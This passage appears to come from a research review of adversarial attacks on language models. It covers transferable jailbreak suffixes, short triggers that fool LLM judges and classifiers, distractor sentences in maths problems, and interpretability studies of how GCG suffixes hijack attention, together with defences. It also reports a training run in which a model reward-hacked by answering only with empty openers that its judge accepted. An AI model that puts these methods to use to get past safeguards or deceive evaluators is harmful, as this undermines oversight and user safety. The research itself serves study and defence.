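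Readable attacks can transfer to robust models if they have already beaten other robust models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on 15 models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred widely. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models, but 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.5.

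Liao and Sun saw the same asymmetry between Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Ball and colleagues saw it between Llama-3.2 and Qwen. An attacker who wants a suffix that transfers should therefore search on the most robust open model available. But GCG seldom finds a working suffix on such a model, and its success rates on Llama-3 were only 2% and 5%.

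## Tests of very short triggers on AI judges, classifiers and reasoning models

Jailbreak suffixes have to overcome a model's training to refuse, but an attacker who only wants a wrong verdict or a wrong answer usually faces no such training. The attacker may want a high mark for a poor summary, a "yes" for a solution that doesn't solve the problem, or a mistake in a maths problem. The strings that achieve this can be much shorter than the usual 20 tokens, and the shortest is a single blank space.

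Success rates for these attacks can't be compared with those for jailbreaks. If a string makes a model that chooses between two labels guess at random, the model will get about half of its previously correct answers wrong, which looks like a 50% success rate. A chatbot that is equally confused writes nonsense, which a strict judge counts as a failed jailbreak. A jailbreak also has to get a long, useful answer from a model trained to refuse, whereas an attack on a judge or classifier only has to change a one-word verdict.

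Wrong verdicts are easier to count than successful jailbreaks. An empty answer to a maths problem is wrong however a judge scores it, so the judge errors that distort jailbreak rates matter less here. But the studies' results can't be ranked against each other, because they use different measures, including changes in average scores, false positive rates and ratios of error rates.

### Four words that raise a score

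Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for phrases that raise the score a judge gives to any text. They used FlanT5-xl, a small open model, to score summaries and chatbot replies. They built each phrase with a greedy search, which tries every word in an English word list at the end of the text, keeps the one that raises the average score most, and repeats this for the next word. Each search used only 40 summaries or 24 replies, and the method worked better than GCG.

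Raina and colleagues tested two ways of judging. In absolute scoring, the judge gives each text a mark out of 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts, and the researchers averaged the result over both orders of the texts. They ran a separate search for each row and each method in the table below.

| Quality judged | Average mark without phrase | Average mark with four-word phrase | Chance of winning a comparison with four-word phrase |
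|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 54.1% |

In scoring for overall quality, adding a four-word phrase to a text closed about 80% of the gap between the average score and the maximum. Nearly every text with the phrase ranked first among its rivals. In pairwise comparisons, adding a phrase barely raised a text's average chance of winning above the 50% baseline.

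Raina and colleagues suggest that in absolute scoring, a phrase only has to turn the input into one that the model handles poorly and happens to score highly. In a comparison, the same phrase has to work against whatever text the input is compared with.

The comparison format itself seems to make FlanT5-xl harder to fool, though its greater accuracy when comparing summaries may also contribute. Its comparative rankings for overall quality had a correlation of 0.55 with human rankings, against 0.25 for its absolute marks. However, on the continuity of replies the two methods were almost equally accurate (0.44 and 0.43), and the absolute marks still rose far more.

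This protection takes much more computation, because ranking 16 summaries requires 240 runs of the model instead of 16. It may also fail against a stronger search. *FlipJev* cites work in which optimised injections made a judge select the attacker's response.

Phrases found on FlanT5-xl also raised the scores that Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 gave, though all of these models are now obsolete. The effect was most reliable for continuity and less reliable for overall quality. On GPT-3.5, shorter phrases tended to work better than longer ones. Raina and colleagues suspect that the later words overfit to FlanT5-xl. If so, an attacker who can't query the target has a reason to keep the phrase short.

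As a defence, Raina and colleagues tried flagging improbable text. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right, of 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text would already score 0.67, because half of the test texts contained an attack phrase. The detector at its best caught 85% of the attacked texts but also flagged about 23% of the clean ones. If one exam essay in a hundred contained an attack phrase, only about 4% of the flagged essays would actually contain one. Detection seems no easier against stronger attacks. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of the cases produced by JudgeDeceiver, an optimised attack on judges.

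### Empty answers that a judge accepts

The judge in those experiments had no correct answer to compare with. A judge given the correct answer should be much harder to fool, since it only needs to check whether two answers match.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were openers, words or phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish that introduce a solution but don't give one. The questions came from five test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad problems and general knowledge. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reject any unclear or incomplete solution, so every acceptance was a mistake.

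| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report a headline rate "as high as 80%", which is about the average for Llama-3-70B. Some individual rates were higher. Each judge saw each response once, at temperature 0, so repeated tries did not raise any of these figures.

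An average can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, had an average acceptance rate of 9.7%, but it accepted one of the openers on 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness either. When Zhao and colleagues compared verdicts on real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human markers (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

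Larger Qwen2.5 judges were not always safer. False positives were rare in the smallest model, which was useless as a judge anyway, and common at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 to 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. The researchers had sometimes seen Claude 4 do this.

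To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

The explanation probably doesn't cover every judge. If it did, errors would be most common on problems the judge can solve. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, with far more errors on school arithmetic than on AIME. But Llama-3-70B had an error rate of 83.4% on school arithmetic and 89.1% on AIME, where it would presumably seldom find the right answer by itself.

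Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. Doing so lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Blocking the ten responses wouldn't solve the problem, because there are many others. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and words for ones close in meaning to the English openers, and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. The most effective had a false positive rate of 50% on school arithmetic. Small changes in wording still made a large difference, and adding an article before a one-word opener cut its false positive rate on the same test set from 40.1% to 7.6%.

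### What such a judge does to a model in training

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness by accident, with no attacker involved, while using reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In this training, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the rewarded answers become more probable.

Suppose that the judge accepts a share h of the model's real attempts and a share f of empty openers. If the model writes an opener instead of an attempt a share u of the time, its average reward is

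(1 − u) × h + u × f

This rises with u whenever f is greater than h. For example, if 50% of real attempts and 90% of openers pass, the reward is highest when the model stops attempting the questions. The training process does not distinguish this undeserved reward from earned reward.

A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The penalty for drifting too far from the original model was too weak to keep training from collapsing, and answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, the trained model answered 94% with only the same two-word opener, and nearly all its other answers were also just openers. The judge rated about 90% of the answers correct.

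The model had in effect found a universal trigger for its own judge, so the run would have looked very successful to anyone who checked only the reward. The model probably found the trigger easily, since many ordinary solutions start with such an opener and it only had to stop there.

### Training the judge on truncated answers

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing training set of 160,000 answers, each with a verdict. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences usually restate the task without solving it, so Zhao and colleagues labeled them all "no". They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples.

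The new judge's false positive rate averaged 0.1% and never exceeded 2.9%. Its agreement with human markers on real answers was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the untrained model, so it had not become too strict in general. The ten test responses weren't in the training data. The rates for punctuation marks also fell, although the added examples were all sentences.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Another judge, which its developers trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%. Ordinary training as a judge seems to have lowered the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the truncated answers from 1.1% to 0.1%. The prompt also changed for the first of these drops, which may have contributed. The truncated answers helped mainly in the worst cases, where the highest rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

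A version with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse, with an average of 0.8% and a maximum of 5.4%. Both tests used responses chosen in advance, and a search aimed at the new judges might find others that work. Even a low rate could matter in reinforcement learning, because a model generates a huge number of answers during training, and whatever passes is reinforced. However, training would favor an opener that passes 3% of the time only on questions where real attempts pass less often.

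### Suffixes of four to ten tokens for classifiers

Wallace and colleagues searched for a separate trigger for each task, whereas Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for a single suffix that lowers accuracy on five tasks. They attacked three open models with fewer than two billion parameters, used as classifiers. The classifier's answer is whichever label, such as "yes" or "no", the model gives the highest probability.

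The search is a continuous one, like that of Biswas and colleagues, with random noise added to encourage exploration. The suffix can't contain any of the label words. For a correct label y with one spelling, the search maximises the average of

log p(y | no input) − log p(y | x + s)

The second term rewards suffixes that make the correct label unlikely. Soor and colleagues added the first term to correct for a model's tendency to favour one label regardless of the input. But the suffix doesn't affect that term, so for a label with one spelling it is a constant and can't change which suffix is best. When a label has several spellings, the correction only changes how much weight each spelling gets. The objective therefore doesn't prevent a suffix from making the model give every input the same label.

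A companion paper, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), used the same models, tasks and lengths but found the suffixes by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen2-1.5B with suffixes found on that model.

| Task | Accuracy without suffix | Fall with 4 tokens | Fall with 6 tokens | Fall with 10 tokens |
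|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89% | 14 points | 9 points | 21 points |
| Entailment | 83% | 22 points | 21 points | 24 points |
| Paraphrase detection | 74% | 46 points | 50 points | 43 points |
| Yes/no questions | 70% | 11 points | 14 points | 19 points |
| Physical common sense | 65% | 4 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Average | 76% | 19 points | 20 points | 21 points |

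Going from four tokens to ten added only about two points on average, so most of the damage came from the first few tokens.

On paraphrase detection, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model must have been making a systematic mistake, such as giving the rarer label to almost everything. Phi-1.5, another of the three models, also seems to have made a systematic mistake. Its accuracy on this task fell by exactly 46 points with suffixes of all three lengths, whether they came from Phi-1.5 itself or from Qwen. Different suffixes would be unlikely to cause the same drop in all six cases unless they all pushed the model towards a constant answer.

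The suffixes transferred unevenly between models. Four-token suffixes from Qwen lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points on Phi-1.5 but only 6 on TinyLlama, the third model. One suffix from Phi-1.5 raised TinyLlama's accuracy on yes/no questions by 15 points. TinyLlama had scored only 52% on those questions without a suffix, so it had little accuracy to lose.

On Qwen, four-token triggers found with a search in the style of Wallace and colleagues lowered accuracy by 13 points on average, compared with 19 for the new method. The older search did better on physical common sense, where it lowered accuracy by 16 points and the new method by 4. It is therefore a respectable baseline even on models from 2023 and 2024.

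### How a universal string can beat a tailored one

*FlipJev* tested a more recent target, Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Jev answered a yes/no question about each document, such as whether a news text is about sport. The researchers attacked only documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered yes, and an attack succeeded if it changed the answer to no. The suffix could not name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

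The universal suffixes flipped 43% of held-out documents, compared with 32% for tailored searches. They were 10 to 27 tokens long, about 0.5% of the length of a full scientific paper. None was an instruction to give a particular answer, and five standard prompt injections with instructions to give the wrong label flipped no held-out documents. The exact wording of the suffixes mattered, since every altered version the researchers tested flipped at most 4% of documents.

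At first sight the universal suffix shouldn't be able to win. Let f(d, s) be the probability of a wrong answer on document d with suffix s. For any universal suffix u,

the highest f(d, s) over all suffixes s ≥ f(d, u)

because a search on document d is free to choose u as well. But this holds for the best suffix that exists, and the search may not find it.

The query budgets also differed by more than the numbers of candidates did. A tailored search used one query for each of its 2,000 candidates, but a universal search tested each of its 5,000 on ten training documents, which took up to 50,000 queries. Successful tailored searches needed a median of 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, so a larger budget would have narrowed the gap or closed it. Per dataset, the two methods used about the same number of queries, up to 40,000 for 20 tailored searches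 and up to 50,000 for the universal search, which used them all to find a single string.

Scoring each candidate on ten documents may also guide the search better. If a document is hard to attack, almost every candidate may leave the probability of a wrong answer near zero, so the search can't distinguish the candidates that are closer to working. With ten documents, a partial improvement is likely to raise that probability on some of them. Averaging also reduces noise, which matters because this model's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests.

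Moving suffixes between datasets gave the clearest sign that the searches had missed better ones. The suffix found on full scientific papers flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets without any further search. On those five, the tailored searches had flipped 5% to 55% of their targets, and the datasets' own universal suffixes had flipped 10% to 67%.

The overall advantage of the universal suffixes is somewhat uncertain. They did better than the other method on four datasets and worse on five. They scored 63% against 5% on DBpedia, which contains encyclopedia entries, but 10% against 30% on news texts. The two methods were also tested on different documents, and the 95% confidence intervals for their overall results overlap slightly (37% to 49% for the universal suffixes and 26% to 40% for the other method).

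### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

A trigger can also make a model fail at a problem it would normally solve. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) introduced CatAttack, which adds a sentence to a maths problem without changing the problem itself. The attack targeted reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so Rajeev and colleagues searched for triggers on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They took 1,618 problems that it had solved correctly and had GPT-4o add text to each one, with up to 20 attempts per problem. The added text made DeepSeek V3 answer 574 of the problems (35%) wrongly. They then gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which answered 114 of them wrongly.

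Rajeev and colleagues checked these successes by hand and found that many were not real. Only 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning as the original, and the model was wrong on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the successes were real. From these, they picked three sentences that fit any problem: general financial advice, a piece of trivia about cats, and a question that suggests a particular wrong number.

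They tested these on 225 other problems. In the abstract, they report an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but DeepSeek R1's error rate actually tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%. For a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's answers, the error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

These figures also count an attack on a problem as successful if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Each sentence had a smaller effect on its own.

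| Error rate as a multiple of the base rate | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Trivia | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Misleading question | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Three tries would produce more errors than one even if the sentences did nothing. If 1.5% is the average error rate for a single answer, and errors are independent, three plain attempts at each problem would include at least one error on

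1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

of problems, almost exactly the 4.5% that Rajeev and colleagues report. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, slightly more than the reported 8.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so three plain attempts would in practice give a lower figure, and the sentences may well have some effect. But the combined rates can't show it without a control in which the models get three attempts at the plain problem.

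The rates for single sentences don't have this flaw, and two of them suggest a real effect on R1. But the counts are small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four wrong answers, and double that is about seven. The trivia, which gives the attack its name, had no measurable effect on R1, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of an error.

The misleading question had the largest effect on R1. It isn't really irrelevant to the problem, because it proposes an answer. In one published example, R1 solved a geometry problem correctly in about 2,300 tokens. With the question added, it wrote about 16,400 tokens, reached contradictions and gave the suggested number as its answer.

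Longer answers may be the more practical problem, because they take more time and money even when they are correct. With a trigger, 16.2% of R1's answers were more than twice as long as the original answer, as were 32.5% of the smaller Qwen model's, 9.9% of OpenAI o1's and 6.0% of OpenAI o3-mini's. Answer length also varies when a model gets the same problem twice, and Rajeev and colleagues do not compare these shares with figures for repeats without a trigger, so it is unclear how much of the extra length the triggers caused.

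## Interventions inside the model: why a few tokens can outweigh the request

Some short strings work on almost any request, but success rates don't explain how. Researchers with access to a model's weights can investigate by running the model on an attack, blocking or overwriting one part of the computation, and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments suggest that an adversarial suffix works mainly by displacing the request's influence on a few fixed tokens just before the answer. It is less clear why some suffixes do this for many requests and others for only a few.

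### Attention and the template tokens

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token position has a representation, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. Information moves between positions only through attention. For a position j, a component called an attention head gives every position up to j a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

output at j = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wⱼvⱼ

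where vᵢ is a list of numbers that the head derives from the representation at position i. Each layer has several heads, and the model adds all their outputs to the representation at j.

Each token position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A suffix comes after the request, so it can affect only the positions that follow, not how the model represents the request.

The first of those positions hold template tokens, which come before the answer. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These tokens are the same for every request, but their representations differ because attention adds information from the preceding text. The model computes the first token of its answer from the representation at the last template token.

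*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues that safety-trained models rely too heavily on the information gathered at template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted template tokens partway through answers and found that the model's representations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than its representations at the answer's own tokens.

### Blocking and copying the suffix's influence

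*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) studied GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif ran 300 searches, each on a single request, and added strings from intermediate rounds to get 1,200 suffixes. They tried every suffix on 741 requests, almost 900,000 prompts in all, and graded the answers with a StrongREJECT classifier. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

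Researchers traced the suffix's influence in 1,000 successful attacks by stopping one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when this was done to the template tokens, while doing it to the opening of the answer caused only occasional failures.

The suffixes must do more than produce the affirmative opening that GCG searches for. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the link and forced the answer to start with "Sure" or with neutral tokens, and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they instead supplied a full affirmative opening, a technique known as prefilling, blocking the link still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes. Prefilling also succeeded more often with the suffixes than with a filler string.

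The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each pairing a failed attack with a successful one for the same request. While the model processed the failed attack, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful one. In most cases the model then complied. Also replacing the outputs at the first few answer tokens raised the success rate slightly.

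Nearly all these attacks depend on the link from the suffix to the template, and what passes through it is usually enough for them to succeed. This dependence is less surprising than it sounds, since the suffix's only other route to the answer is direct attention from the answer. Neither experiment isolates what the suffix contributes, because blocking the link removes everything that passes along it and copying restores everything, including whatever remains of the request.

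### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let y be the total attention output at that token, summed over all heads, and let y_S be the part that comes from the suffix. The dominance score is

D = (y_S · y) / (y · y)

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so D is roughly the suffix's share of the output.

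Take a made-up case with only two numbers per list. The suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), so the total is (4, 0). The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, and the rest scores 0.25. The second numbers cancel out and don't count. (When contributions pull in opposite directions, a score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so "share" is only an approximation.)

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests: random strings, irrelevant facts, style instructions, demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds. In one successful attack on a 26-layer model, the request's contribution faded from about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. They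 call this hijacking.

Handwritten jailbreaks can succeed with much lower dominance, so extreme dominance seems typical of GCG suffixes but not required for jailbreaks in general.

### How well dominance predicts universality

For 350 of the suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance score over a set of harmful requests and compared it with universality, the share of the 741 requests on which the suffix worked. In layer 20, the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if both measures rank the suffixes in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers chose the layer using ten requests and found similar values on 20 others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62.

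The link between a suffix's dominance and its success on other requests remained when the comparison included only attempts that the model had refused. This suggests that dominant suffixes don't score highly only because the model is already about to comply. The link also remained when dominance was measured on a single random request. A suffix's dominance therefore helps predict how well it will work on other requests, even before the model has generated a token.

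Still, a correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Dominance accounts for roughly 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in the universality ranking. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would also be the more universal about 69% of the time. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but a dominant suffix isn't necessarily universal.

Even the 30% may not be entirely causal. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, so many are earlier and later versions of the same string. Dominance rises during a search, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between unfinished and finished suffixes. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow if its calculation treats related suffixes as independent.

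Changing the suffix search gives better evidence that attention from the template tokens to the suffix plays a causal role, though it also shows that the finding can strengthen attacks. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded this attention during the search, suffixes found on a single request became more universal with no extra computation. Their average success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

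### Damping the strongest contributions

If suffixes depend on a few unusually strong contributions to the template tokens, weakening those contributions should stop the attack and leave ordinary requests mostly unaffected. Ben-Tov and colleagues selected the 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest weights and reduced their contributions to a tenth of their original size. The method requires neither training nor knowledge of which tokens form the suffix.

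They measured the loss in performance with AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model | ASR before and after | AlpacaEval before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0%, 9.3% | 65.6%, 63.4% | 56.7%, 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0%, 16.3% | 35.2%, 34.2% | 57.5%, 56.9% |
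| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0%, 23.7% | 54.3%, 52.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.5, and the models lost at most about 2 points on either test. The defence was weakest on the largest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Ben-Tov and colleagues built each test set of 1,500 prompts so that 60% had already succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. The identical starting rates therefore don't measure how vulnerable the models are. The drop is real, but it applies to that mixture of prompts.

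The suffixes also came from searches on undefended models. A search against the damped model might find strings that spread their influence over many weaker links, which the 1% rule would miss. Circuit breakers, a training defence, stopped almost all of AmpleGCG-Plus's attacks but did much worse against Huang and colleagues' stronger suffixes, so a defence tested only against old attacks deserves some caution.

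### Why the start of the answer matters so much

Changing a few template tokens can decide the whole answer partly because safety training mostly affects the answer's first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model by giving both models harmful answers and measuring their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

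An extreme case shows why this is fragile. Suppose that a harmful answer has the tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and that safety training has reduced the probability of h₁ to 0 but left every later token with a probability of 1 once the previous ones are there. Then

p(whole answer | request) = 0 × 1 × 1 × … = 0

The model looks perfectly safe. But if anything else supplies h₁, the model will produce the rest with certainty.

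Real models are less extreme but behave similarly. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. Starting an answer with a refusal can also reduce harmful answers. The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal.

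One proposed explanation for the influence of the first few tokens is that models rarely learn to refuse after they have started to comply. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always refuses from the start gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

To supply that practice, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text contained 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This resembles adversarial training but doesn't require searching for an attack.

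| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, requests from another test set, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The extra training nearly eliminated the prefilling attack, but GCG still succeeded almost 20% of the time. If GCG worked only by getting the model to produce the first few words, the two attacks should have become about equally weak. The difference fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes help even when the opening is already there. The cause could also be simpler. GCG is a search, so it may adapt to the retrained model, while the prefilled text stays the same.

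Safety training can reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Averaged over three models, a method that presents training examples in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

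### What happens to the refusal direction

Dominance may also explain how a suffix pushes a model's activations away from refusal. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, this push was the best predictor of transfer. They took their refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

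Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each they found one direction r, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every activation a by computing

a − (a · r) r

The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, the models refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous.

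The next experiment tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests. With a random suffix of the same length, the activations at the last token still pointed strongly towards refusal. With the adversarial suffix, they closely resembled those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

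A plausible explanation is that certain heads normally attend to the harmful request and write a refusal signal at the template tokens. The suffix would draw their attention away, weakening the signal so that the model starts to comply. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on a small model, and they call the analysis preliminary.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message), but only 22.6% with it. Something other than the removed direction must have produced those extra refusals.

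Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on plain harmful requests and on successful attacks, including GCG. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed to refusal on plain requests but not under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, became more active under attack.

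To test whether the first group of heads matters, the researchers pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal on plain requests with no attack text. Changing eight heads raised the success rate from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. A jailbreak can therefore work by disabling a small part of the model, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

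The heads that stay active suggest that the model still represents the request as harmful while it complies. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses such signals and needs no training. With Llama-3-8B, its average F1 score over ten test sets was 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. With Llama-2-7B, it was only 0.752.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the request almost disappears from the last template token. The two findings can be reconciled because the active heads responded more strongly to the attack text than to the request. Part of the surviving signal may therefore reflect the presence of an attack rather than the harmfulness of the request. That could still be useful for detection, but it would be weaker evidence that the model retains information about the request.

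### Suffixes as meaningful features

Dominance measures how strongly a suffix affects the template tokens, but not what it adds to them. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a suffix can carry a meaningful feature, such as a style of answer, that overrides the model's training to refuse.

The main experiment used 1,000 ordinary, harmless requests whose answers had been rewritten either as poems or as numbered points. The researchers searched for a suffix that would make the model answer any request in that format, then added the suffix to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

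| Suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmless requests answered in the format | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR | Mistral-7B, harmless requests answered in the format | Mistral-7B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

The suffix for numbered points bypassed Llama-2's safety training on two thirds of harmful requests, although the search had used no harmful text. Wang and Qi also observed that their optimised suffixes tended to produce numbered steps. A numbered list may get past shallow safety training because it leaves no room for an apology at the start.

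The poem suffix controlled the format of harmless answers equally well but never broke Llama-2, so carrying a feature is not enough to break the model. To see why, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final representation of the combined request and suffix with its representation of each alone. They used versions of the suffixes made of freely adjusted numbers instead of tokens, whose success rates also differed widely (3.8% and 99.4%).

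| Text before the answer | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request and row of exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Request and poem suffix | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Request and GCG suffix | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Request and numbered-points suffix | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The suffixes that jailbroke the model were the ones that outweighed the request. Zhao and colleagues present this as support for the feature account, but it supports the dominance account at least as well. The pattern may also be partly a result of refusal rather than its cause. A model about to refuse will probably have a final representation like the one for the plain request, whatever its reason for refusing.

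They also searched for suffixes using harmful answers, then added those suffixes to harmless requests to see whether the answers took on a style. One suffix made many answers look like programs in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made them repetitive. Each produced its style in answers to a little over half of the harmless requests and jailbroke Llama-2 on about 90% of harmful ones.

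Not every suffix produced a visible style. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the others may have no feature, or may have one that people don't recognise. The second possibility makes the broad version of the hypothesis hard to refute, because no observation of the answers could count against it. The narrower claim, that some suffixes work through a recognisable style, is well supported.

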